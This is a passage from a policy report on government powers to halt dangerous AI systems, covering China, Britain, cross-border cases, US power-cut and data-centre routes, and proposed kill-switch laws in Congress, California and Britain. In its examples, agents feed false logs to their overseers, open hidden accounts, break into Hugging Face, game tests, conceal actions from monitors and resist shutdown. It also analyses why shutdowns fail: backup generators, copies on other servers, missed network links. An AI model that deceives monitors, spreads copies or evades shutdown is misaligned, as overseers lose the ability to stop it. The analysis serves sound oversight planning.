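Planning has also treated AI mostly as a long-term problem. In February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis was asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss of control. He replied that the 2025 edition mentioned AI as a chronic risk (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In an earlier answer about cyberattacks, he described the Civil Contingencies Act as "deliberately broad ranging" (Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime* (2025)). The next official review of the Act is due by 2027.

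UK ministers often cite data protection, equality, competition and online safety law as existing controls on AI. Two of these laws allow quick action. The data-protection regulator can require a company to comply with an urgent notice after 24 hours. Under the Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a service, and the court can act provisionally if waiting would be too dangerous. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, cited the blocking power in January 2026, after the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people on the social network X. But Parliament designed the Act for harmful content, so it would be little help against an AI agent that was breaking into computers.

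### China's powers and the record of their use

China has regulated generative AI since 15 August 2023 through its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. If a provider breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or the breach is serious, the authorities can order it to suspend the service. When a foreign service breaks the rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, can tell other bodies to block it. But the measures cover only services offered to the public in China. They exempt models that companies and research institutes develop but don't offer to the public, including internal prototypes.

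Chinese officials could turn to broader laws in that case. Under the Cybersecurity Law, the State Council, China's cabinet, can approve temporary limits on network communications in a particular area to deal with a major public security incident. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, allows authorities handling an accident to close premises and stop business activities that might worsen the harm. In a public security incident, they can also control the electricity supply in a specified area. On paper, officials could use these powers to stop a training run even if the developer had not broken any AI rules.

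China's revised National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security among the risks that officials should prepare for. Two months later Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China needed early warning and emergency response systems for AI. But the plan is a general framework for all kinds of disasters and doesn't set out how officials would halt a model.

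The reporting rules are much more precise. Since 1 November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and most other network operators have had four. An incident qualifies if, for example, it causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). For the most serious incidents, provincial officials must inform the CAC within another hour. If everyone met the deadlines, national officials would learn of such an incident within about five hours of an ordinary company discovering it, whereas OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach.

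These are general cybersecurity rules, and they apply more readily to a victim like Hugging Face than to the developer of the agents that attacked it. They hardly cover a model that has only behaved alarmingly in a test.

China has used its power to suspend AI services, but the known cases are minor. In 2024 a district office of the CAC in Chongqing made an AI writing site switch off its text generator for 15 days because the generator had produced prohibited content. In 2025 the CAC reported acting against more than 3,500 AI apps, agents and other products in the first part of a campaign against misuse. No Chinese authority is publicly known to have halted a frontier model or a training run for safety reasons.

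The best evidence of how quickly China can act is the case of Didi, a ride-hailing company that listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the CAC stopped it from registering new users, and two days after that the regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app. China could therefore probably withdraw a domestic chatbot within days if its leaders wanted to. The case is weaker evidence of whether they would give up a leading model while competing with the United States. Chinese secrecy would also make it hard for outsiders to learn about a halt, let alone judge whether it was justified.

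### When the company, the computers and the users are in different countries

Suppose a Californian developer runs a model in an Irish data centre, and an agent using it attacks hospitals in Britain. The British government would face the emergency without controlling the company or the data centre. It could order British networks to block the traffic, though the agent might find another route. Ireland could act against the data centre if Irish law allowed it. The United States could order the developer to stop if one of its statutes applied, which is uncertain. The quickest solution might be for British officials to persuade the company to stop the model.

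| Where the government is | What it can reach directly | What an order could leave running |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's country | The company, and through it the copies it controls | Copies that other people hold |
| The data centre's country | The building and its operator | Copies in data centres elsewhere |
| The users' country | Local sales and network access | The model itself, abroad |

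A developer's home government can therefore do much more than other governments can, without asking them first. In June, the US government cut off Anthropic's customers abroad as well as in the United States. Four days later, in a British debate, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah cited that decision as a reason to worry about relying on foreign technology (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

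A country can sometimes do little to halt an AI system developed abroad. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how its chatbot used personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante disagreed and on 30 January ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. By then DeepSeek's app had disappeared from the Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order, and anyone who had downloaded them could keep running the model.

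OpenAI obeyed the Garante in 2023 partly because it wanted to keep its European customers. The EU has similar leverage over most large American developers, and the AI Act requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU whom officials can contact. But the United States can retaliate. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google in July 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price", Soares reports. Ordering the withdrawal of a leading American model would probably cause a worse dispute, and that prospect might make the Commission hesitate when delay would be most dangerous.

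### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China are the two governments best placed to order frontier developers to stop. On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). They also agreed to a wider dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November.

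China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day in almost the same words, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese version refers to "AI incidents" and the American one to "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred term, super intelligence. Neither version defines an incident, which matters much more than the difference in terms.

Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, thinks one likely reason for a warning between the United States and China would be an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. China already has rules requiring fast reporting of network incidents. The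 United States has no such federal requirement for AI developers, so the US government might have nothing to pass on until a company volunteered information.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries "also expect to exchange best practices" for testing models before release. But he said they were still establishing the direct channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Neither government has announced using the channel.

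Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise lost time trying to work out whether China or a rogue AI had attacked them. A working channel with China might have helped by letting them ask. Chinese officials would deny an attack whether or not China was responsible, so the Americans would want technical records to support the answer. Those records might also reveal what China's best models can do, and each side wants to hide its models' capabilities from the other.

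## How a shutdown order would be carried out

A shutdown order from any government has to reach someone who can switch the system off. That was easy in June 2026, because Anthropic ran both models itself and obeyed within five hours. Colgan and colleagues examine harder cases, in which the developer can't or won't stop the system. They arrange the possible measures in six steps, with cutting the electricity last because it is the least precise and most expensive.

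| Measure | Who has to act | What could prevent it from working |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The developer, or the company using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough, or the system conceals its activity |
| 2. Disconnect the system voluntarily and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
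| 4. Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to cut the connection | Internet carriers, the exchanges where networks meet, and the data centre's operator | One missed connection is enough to keep the system online |
| 6. Cut off grid electricity | The utility, the grid operator and the government | The site has backup power, or the system can use computers abroad |

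A developer may already be unable to carry out a shutdown order for some copies of its model. Evidence in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon indicated that the company can't shut down copies of Claude on military systems.

Developers are trying to speed up the lower-level shutdown steps. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would avoid a repeat of 27 June, when staff explained away an alert, but would work only on systems OpenAI controls. A false alarm could stop a useful system before anyone had looked at the evidence. A capable system might also resist being shut down, as Semafor noted when the Kill Switch Act was introduced.

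### An agent on rented servers

Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. They do not base their argument on a threat to civilisation, because officials facing one might ignore the legal obstacles. They identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including trouble finding the agent, backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties.

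In one example, a mid-sized firm's own hacking agent feeds it false logs while breaking into other organisations. The agent also demands payments, which it presents as consulting fees. It has opened new accounts under the firm's verified billing arrangements, and nobody has a complete list of them to cancel. The firm sees no reason to act, and the developer has no way to stop the agent.

That leaves the data centre's operator, which rents out space and electricity and has probably never heard of the agent. Cutting off a customer who pays the bills might breach a contract, so the operator's lawyers would probably ask for a court order. Colgan and colleagues also conclude that if companies don't act voluntarily, the realistic route is through the courts.

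When there is evidence of a crime, federal agents can obtain a search warrant from a court by telephone and seize servers the same day. But a seizure can affect more than its target. In June 2011, FBI agents pursuing one customer of a hosting company took whole racks of equipment from a data centre in Reston, Virginia, and knocked unrelated websites offline.

Under the All Writs Act of 1789, a judge can also order a company that has done nothing wrong to help carry out a warrant. The Supreme Court upheld such an order against a telephone company in 1977. In February 2016, a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone, but Apple refused and challenged the order. The government dropped its request about six weeks later, after finding another way to unlock the phone. An operator that fought a shutdown order could cause a similar delay unless the judge insisted on immediate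 compliance.

Officials also have to know which building to go to. The United States had 1,163 data centres in operation last year and 578 under construction, according to the market tracker Clearview, cited in Connecticut Public's *Data center climate emissions are worse than previously thought, Harvard study finds* (2026). Operators rarely publish their electricity use, so the Harvard researchers had to estimate it from satellite images and a private company's data.

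A new registry would help officials find a large training site. In October the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) let PJM, the country's largest grid operator, record the location and power supply of every user that needs 50 megawatts or more (T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*). The registry wouldn't show which models run at each site, and it might miss a smaller data centre where the firm in the example rents its servers.

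### Cutting the network connection

If the operator won't act, the government could try to disconnect the building from the internet. This would stop an agent from attacking computers elsewhere while leaving the power on, so other customers' data would be safe. A cooperative operator could unplug only the cables of the customer whose servers run the agent.

Without the operator's help, officials would have to reach every network company that serves the site. If there were ten, each with an independent 95% chance of acting in time, the chance that all ten would do so is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Colgan and colleagues call the legal powers for this step ill-suited, untested or both. For example, Section 706 of the Communications Act covers wired networks only during a war or the threat of one.

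### Who can order a power cut

A utility's control-room staff can usually disconnect a large data centre within minutes. The legal authority to do so is harder to identify, because states regulate electricity sales to customers and federal powers mostly concern the wider grid.

| Who gives the order | When the power applies | How long it would probably take |
|---|---|---|
| The utility | A dangerous condition, an unpaid bill or a term in the customer's contract | Minutes for a danger, but at least ten days for an unpaid bill in Texas |
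| The state's utility commission | A breach of its rules, or an emergency under state law | Days to months |
| The energy secretary, under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act | War, or an emergency such as a shortage of electricity | Up to three days, judging by recent orders |
| The energy secretary, after the president declares a grid security emergency | An attack that threatens the electricity grid | Hours, in principle |
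| A federal judge | A crime or another legal claim | Hours to days, or longer if the company resists |

Legislators wrote none of these powers with AI in mind. Texas lets a utility disconnect a customer without notice while a known dangerous condition exists, but the rule is plainly meant for hazards such as faulty wiring. A utility that used it against an AI agent might have to defend itself in court, and its engineers couldn't judge whether the agent was dangerous.

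Utilities can also interrupt customers when electricity is short. A 2025 Texas law requires large new users, including data centres, to have equipment that allows this. In Mississippi, the utility Entergy warned Amazon that it would have to take the company's data centres off the grid at peak times, according to The Information's *How Amazon Rewired Its Data Centers After Mississippi Power Warning*. So the physical means to cut off a data centre exist in some places, but they are meant for electricity shortages, and a rogue AI system might not cause one.

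Section 202(c) has the same weakness. The energy secretary can use it in wartime, after a sudden rise in demand or when generation or transmission capacity is short, according to POWER Magazine's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026). The statute also covers "other causes", a phrase repeated in the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06*, and a government lawyer could argue that a rogue AI is one of them. But the section authorises the secretary to order connections and the generation or delivery of electricity, and doesn't mention cutting off a customer.

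Courts may also read the statute narrowly. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit struck down an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open, and called the statute "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop" (quoted in Hayek, 2026, *Energy Department Orders PJM To Dispatch Units, Backup Power Through Mid-October*).

When the power applies, the Department of Energy can use it quickly. Its *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026), a notice about the order of 1 September, records that PJM applied that same day. The department's other notices show that the May and July orders each came one day after the application, and the June order came after three days. But in all four cases, the grid operator had asked for help with an ordinary electricity problem.

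The power to act in a grid security emergency would fit better if an AI agent were attacking the grid itself. Since 2015 the Federal Power Act has let the energy secretary order emergency measures once the president has declared such an emergency in writing. The secretary can issue these orders without notice or a hearing, for up to 15 days at a time. The definition of a grid security emergency includes a "malicious act using electronic communication", so lawyers might argue about whether an AI agent can act maliciously. An attack on only hospitals or banks would not meet the definition.

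FERC has been wary of taking decisions away from the states. On the day it approved the registry, it rejected a plan for some large users to voluntarily reduce their consumption before grid emergencies. It found that the plan would "intrude on state jurisdiction over retail rates", T&D World reports. A federal order to disconnect an unwilling customer would probably face a stronger objection, since the rejected plan relied on users' agreement.

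### Backup power

Even a lawful power cut may not stop the computers. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest concentration of data centres, had three such events between July 2024 and July 2026.

In July 2024 a high-voltage line failed and about 70 data centres switched to backup power. About 40 did the same in February 2025. Both figures come from a Wall Street Journal report reproduced in alchristie's *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2026). ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026) puts the first figure at 60 and reports that those data centres stayed on their generators for hours.

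In the third and much larger event, on 22 July 2026, equipment failed on another high-voltage line and data centres using 3.8 gigawatts disconnected from the grid (Howland, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026)). The local utility, Dominion Energy, said it had not cut them off. Their own control systems had detected the disturbance and switched them to backup power (theenergynewsbeat, *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning* (2026)).

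Deliberately cutting a data center's grid power would start the same backup equipment as an accidental outage. Batteries typically keep the servers running for the few minutes diesel generators take to start. The generators can then run until their fuel is gone, often a day or more, and longer if more fuel is delivered. A shutdown order would therefore have to cover the generators too. But someone on site would have to switch them off, and an operator willing to do that could switch off the servers instead.

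The government has a lot of experience moving data centres onto backup power. In the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-33A* (2026), the energy secretary required backup generators at large sites to be ready to run as a last resort before PJM cut off other customers. PJM could call on utilities to help. These orders show that officials can get instructions to data centres quickly, but the orders are meant to reduce the load on the grid while the computers keep working.

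Some sites would be easier to stop than others. *An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips* (Rojas, 2026) describes a very large AI data centre with no backup generators or battery room, so cutting its grid connection would stop it at once. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) reports that the expansion of Colossus, SpaceX's AI data centre in Memphis, runs on dozens of gas turbines. Cutting the grid connection there could leave much of the site running. Officials would also need to control the gas supply, which would involve another company and another legal power.

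Connecticut Public reports that companies in a hurry to build are increasingly installing their own generators. If that continues, disconnecting them from the grid will become an even weaker fallback.

### A training run, a hosted model and a model that anyone can hold

A training run at one large site is the easiest target, because the site has an owner, an address and a conspicuous electricity supply. Malik's *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids* explains that training uses all the chips in unison. Switching off part of the cluster would therefore normally interrupt the whole run.

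The order would also have to cover saved copies of the model. Developers save these regularly so that they can resume training after a fault, and a company could move the latest copy to another cluster and carry on. But few other clusters are large enough, and officials could find most of them. Some developers now connect several sites for a single training run, so officials would have to deliver more orders, but this wouldn't change the problem much.

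A hosted model is harder to shut down because it may run in many data centres at once. If the developer cooperates, the number of sites hardly matters, and in June a single letter was enough. If the developer refuses or has lost control, officials must go to the cloud companies and the data centres one by one. With 20 sites and a 95% chance of stopping each in time, the chance of stopping them all is about 36%. Stopping 19 may still help if the system needs a lot of computing power, but not if one remaining copy can do most of the damage.

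Once people outside the developer hold a model's weights, officials have no complete list of places to send an order. The developer can remove its own download page and ask platforms such as Hugging Face to do the same, but this doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded. Some holders will be abroad, where an American order has no force, and some will be impossible to identify. Cutting the power can stop a copy that officials have found, but other copies may still be running elsewhere, such as in a university basement.

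An order could still slow the model's spread. The largest open models need servers with several expensive chips, and many users rent these from cloud companies that would probably obey. That might be enough against casual misuse, but it wouldn't stop a hostile government or a well-funded criminal group with its own servers.

Colgan and colleagues similarly concede that a power cut is unlikely to work against an agent that can establish itself on new computers faster than officials can find it and issue an order. Vermeer, a RAND researcher, concluded more broadly in 2025 that if a rogue AI had already spread around the world, shutdowns wide enough to hinder it would severely disrupt essential services and would probably still fail because the internet has so many alternative routes.

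Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible". To prepare for the second kind, he argues for investing in resilience now, to limit what an AI system could attack. If a dangerous model's weights are public, securing hospital networks may do more good than improving the shutdown order.

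### What else stops working

A single data centre can host many unrelated services. In September 2025, a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took more than 600 public systems offline, many of them for weeks. Officials planning a shutdown could warn users and save data first, but they might have only minutes to do it.

Hospitals can work without computers for a while, though not well. In July 2022, extreme heat disabled both data centres of Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust. Staff went back to paper records and had to postpone operations and appointments, and some systems took weeks to restore. The trust lost its own servers, so the outage was more like the closure of a data centre than the withdrawal of one AI model. A hospital that uses a model only to draft letters could lose it for a week with little harm to patients.

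A sudden halt can also disturb the electricity supply. When the Virginia data centres left the grid on 22 July, power flickered for about ten minutes from Chicago to Boston and as far south as Miami, theenergynewsbeat reports. Grid operators stabilised the system within minutes without a widespread blackout, so they could probably cope with the loss of one large training site. Closing dozens of sites at once would be much riskier. Officials should warn the grid operator first and, if the danger allows, stop the sites in stages.

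Exemptions can reduce the harm. The federal orders on backup power exempt emergency services, air traffic control and water treatment, according to BGR's *Heatwaves Push US To Use Emergency Energy Backups* (2026). A shutdown order could likewise let hospitals keep using a model while everyone else lost access. But a developer could make that exception quickly only if it already knew which accounts belonged to hospitals, much as Anthropic would have needed to know its users' nationality in June. An exemption makes little sense if the model is out of control.

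Throttling is another way to make a halt less disruptive. The developer limits how many requests each customer can make, or how many actions an agent can take in an hour. A clinic could keep working more slowly, while an agent that depends on thousands of rapid attempts would lose most of its advantage. This would give investigators time, though it wouldn't help if a single request could cause the disaster.

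Officials could throttle a system on weaker evidence than a full halt would require, and keep the halt in reserve. In the earlier calculation, a halt costs 1, the preventable loss is 50, and a tenth of the harm occurs while officials check whether the emergency is real. They should then halt the system without waiting for the check if the chance of a real emergency is above about 17%. If throttling costs a fifth as much and prevents half the loss, it is worth ordering above about 7% (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1 × 25)).

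A fallback model can keep services running after a complete withdrawal, as Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models did in June. Customers still have to check that the replacement works for their purposes, which is easier for a chatbot than for software that helps a doctor choose a dose. Hospitals and other essential services should test a fallback before they need it and make sure it runs in a different data centre from the model it would replace.

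## Proposed shutdown powers and the limits on them

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to consider whether to require developers to be able to move essential services to a backup system. California's government and two members of the British Parliament have proposed shutdown powers too. With an express power, officials would not have to look for an export law or wartime statute that roughly fits. But a president or governor could also use it to punish a company, so the limits on it are important.

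### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites a poll in which 86% of voters wanted developers to have a guaranteed way to shut down their systems. Letting an official order a company to shut down its systems is more controversial.

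The cybersecurity agency CISA, which is part of DHS, would have 90 days after the bill became law to write the rules on off switches, and would have to update them every year. The Homeland Security Secretary could order a developer to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Before that, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The U.S. House of Representatives bill lists four kinds of covered incident, none of which count if they happen during structured testing:

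- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

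The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where feasible, and confirm that it has obeyed. DHS then checks that the company has complied, inspecting the site if necessary, and reports to Congress.

A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The court could suspend the order while it considered the case, but the bill doesn't require it to expedite the case.

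The bill would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for failing to maintain an off switch. A company at the bill's revenue threshold of $500 million a year would earn about $1.4 million a day from its models, so the larger fine would be ruinous. For a company a hundred times as big, it would be about 15% of daily revenue, which some managers might pay to stay ahead of a competitor. DHS must also hold a hearing before it imposes a fine. In an emergency, the Attorney General's power to ask a court to enforce the law would be more useful.

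Under one clause, a violation caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for minor faults in paperwork or software, but read literally, the clause also protects a company whose off switch fails during an emergency.

### Cases the bill might miss

A model that has been trained but not yet offered to customers could meet the bill's $100 million computing test. But its developer must also have earned $500 million the year before from selling access to "such technology". OpenAI would probably meet this revenue test through its existing products, although its lawyers could argue that the revenue has to come from the same model. A laboratory that had never sold anything would be exempt, however dangerous its model was.

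The bill might also not cover a training run at first, because it applies only after the run has used $100 million of computing. The bill measures this at current cloud prices, so if prices halved, a run could use twice as much computing before the bill applied. DHS could correct some of these problems when it updates the definitions, and the bill directs it to consider a system's abilities.

It is also unclear whether the exclusion for testing would cover the Hugging Face break-in, which began as a test of hacking ability but led to the agents attacking a real company. DHS could argue that the agents had left the test by then, since the bill says red-teaming, or adversarial testing, takes place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still trying to complete the test. The bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it doesn't define.

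The bill's timing may explain this gap, since the print on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Some exclusion is necessary, because researchers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown, and a company might test less if each experiment could lead to a government order. The bill could limit the exclusion to behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

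The Secretary could not order a delay before a covered incident has occurred, even if officials foresee the danger. For example, if a company's own test showed that its model could copy itself to outside computers, the Secretary could not stop the company from releasing it the next morning. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the bill for letting the government act on a "credible risk", but those words appear only in the part about the off switches that companies might have to build, not in the part about orders.

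Congress has written a more flexible trigger before. Under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, a federal inspector must order a mine to stop, even if no harm has occurred yet, when its practices create an imminent danger to the public or can reasonably be expected to cause serious and imminent environmental harm.

The bill would have been little help in June, though Lieu's office says it addresses the problems behind both that month's order against Anthropic and the Hugging Face break-in. Fable 5 had obeyed the people who got around its safeguards, and nobody had reported any serious harm, so there was probably no covered incident. The Commerce Department would still have needed its export-control letter, and the bill doesn't abolish or restrict such letters.

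The fourth kind of incident is very broad. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to fix some software, and the agent changes the test so that the faulty software passes. The agent has arguably pursued an unintended goal. The proportionality requirement should prevent DHS from closing a company over that, but the bill would still give officials a reason to intervene.

### California's plan

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest developers to build a kill switch. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September, after the break-ins, he asked state agencies how to require one. The Government Operations Agency responded in November with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, written with advice from four outside experts.

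The report goes further than the bill Newsom vetoed because it would also let the state order a company to use the switch. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds that developers would need independently verified shutdown procedures. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, explains that companies would have to look for ways a shutdown could fail, such as the model resisting or copying itself elsewhere, or an outsider getting access to the shutdown controls. A hostile government could use a badly protected kill switch to disable services that hospitals or banks rely on.

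California's trigger deals better with cases the federal bill might miss. Officials would not have to wait for a catastrophe or a loss of control. The procedures would cover stopping training runs and disabling agents, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, so they could apply to a model with no customers.

The company would have the first chance to contain the danger. CalMatters says the state could intervene if a company refuses to act, while Wiblin says it could intervene if a company isn't already acting. Neither version covers a company that acts too slowly. OpenAI began to contain its agents on 20 July 2026 but didn't stop all use of the main prototype until five days later. A law should let the state intervene if the company's measures are plainly inadequate.

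UA.News reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measures that remove the threat. This is stricter than the federal bill's proportionality requirement, because a company could defeat an order by showing that a milder one would have worked. In the first few hours, officials may not know whether blocking one account is enough. A sensible rule would allow a broad halt at first and require officials to narrow it as they learn more.

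The state would have to lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. Its Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened and revise its safety guidance. Companies would also have to report any loss of control, even one that hurt nobody, so officials could learn from smaller incidents. Most reports would be due within 48 hours, and those about imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours.

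Wiblin expects companies to challenge such a law as a restriction on speech, a denial of due process and an attempt to regulate business outside California. The due process objection looks fairly weak. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld the power to stop dangerous mining without a prior hearing, noting that mine operators could quickly seek relief from the order. California's proposal likewise lets developers go straight to court to ask for a temporary injunction.

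The objection about other states is stronger. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork from confined pigs, even though most of the farms were elsewhere, but those rules applied to meat sold in California. A California order to switch off a model in a Texas data centre would regulate what happens in Texas. California could limit the order to users or computers in California, but then the model could keep running elsewhere.

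Anthropic said it was encouraged by the report but did not specifically endorse the shutdown power. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to work with the Legislature on "real shutdown authority", CalMatters reports. Lawmakers can introduce a bill from 7 December, but by default a law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028.

Wiblin explains two ways to shorten the wait. An urgency law takes effect when the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both, though some might demand a weaker bill. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

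### The British proposals

In Britain, Alex Sobel and Tim Clement-Jones want to add a shutdown power to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. Of the proposals considered here, only Sobel's expressly covers whole data centres.

The government's own Bill already contains a similar power for a narrower range of cases. As introduced, it would place data centres under cybersecurity regulation if their capacity is at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. When a cyber threat endangered national security, the technology secretary could give a regulated company binding directions, such as to isolate high-risk systems. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to £17 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

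One megawatt can run several hundred powerful AI chips, so the Bill would cover many sites that could host a dangerous agent. A minister could plausibly direct the operator to disconnect the servers involved. But a developer that only rented space there might not be a regulated company. The power would also fit a cyberattack much better than a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

Sobel's amendment concerns what ministers could close in Britain, so the government's objection about development abroad doesn't apply to it. A better objection is that closing a data centre would harm its other customers, so a minister with a choice of measures should normally start with the servers or the AI system.

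| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's plan | British Bill and Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control | A cyber threat to national security; Sobel would add catastrophic risks to essential services or human life |
| Who decides | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials | State officials | The technology secretary or, under Sobel's amendment, ministers |
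| Targets | Companies with a sufficiently expensive model and $500 million in annual revenue from it | Large developers of advanced models | Regulated companies, including many data centres; Sobel would add AI systems |
| Speed | Set by the order | Immediate | Set by the direction |
| Review | By the Secretary if asked within 48 hours, or by a court if asked within 60 days | By a court, after the order takes effect | Ordinary judicial review |
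| Expiry | No date | When the imminent danger has passed | No fixed date for directions |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day | For the Legislature to decide | Up to £17 million or 10% of turnover for disobeying a direction |

### How officials could misuse a shutdown power

A broad trigger makes it easier to single out a company. Large developers each run so many agents that at least one has probably pursued an unintended goal. A Homeland Security Secretary who disliked a developer could act on an incident at that company and ignore similar ones at its competitors.

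None of the officials involved in the federal decision would be independent of the president, who can fire the Homeland Security Secretary, the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. That matters because Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism. California's officials might have political motives too. Governor Newsom is widely expected to run for president and could benefit from a public fight with an AI company.

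Congress could require each order to explain how the company's incident differed from similar ones that had not led to an order. This wouldn't stop a determined president, but it would give a judge something specific to examine. The bill's report to Congress would be more useful with a deadline and a public version, which the current draft lacks. The bill also exempts non-public information submitted by companies from freedom-of-information laws.

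A shutdown power could have its greatest effect when nobody formally uses it, through informal requests that courts can't easily review. Suppose the Secretary asks a developer to pause a model voluntarily. The developer agrees because it knows that refusing could lead to an order and fines of $20 million a day. The Secretary hasn't determined that an incident occurred, DHS owes Congress no report, and the company has no order to challenge.

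The Constitution gives developers some protection against coercive requests. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. But a developer would have to prove coercion, and it might not want to sue the department that could shut it down. Requests can be useful because they are quick and leave room for discussion. Requiring officials to record every request to pause or withdraw a model, and to send the list to Congress within, say, a month, would be better than banning requests.

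Emergency orders can also last longer than the emergency. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors have kept renewing it for more than 45 years. The National Emergencies Act has a sunset clause, which ends an emergency on a fixed date unless the president renews it, so it hardly restrains a president who wants to continue.

Orders under the Kill Switch Act have no expiry date, and the 60-day deadline for challenging them in court makes this worse. A company might accept that an order was right in January and see no reason to sue. If the danger had passed by June, the company would have missed the deadline and would have to find another legal route. California's rule is better because it requires officials to lift the order when the imminent danger passes. But the company might still have to prove that the danger had passed, whereas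 with an expiry date, officials would have to explain why the halt should continue.

A variation on the earlier calculation shows why they should have to. Suppose that each week of a halt costs 1 unit, and that a truly dangerous system would do 50 units of harm in a week. Another week is worthwhile if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 1/50, or 2%. Officials start with a chance of 5%, so they order a halt. During the first week, they run a check that would detect a real danger 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. It finds nothing, and the chance falls to about 1%:

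(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) ≈ 0.01

Officials should now lift the halt, though they were right to order it. But if the system was good at hiding what it did, the same check might detect a real danger only 30% of the time. A clean result would then lower the chance of danger only to about 3.6%, and the halt should continue. A renewal hearing should therefore look closely at whether the check could have found the problem.

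### What states changed after Covid-19

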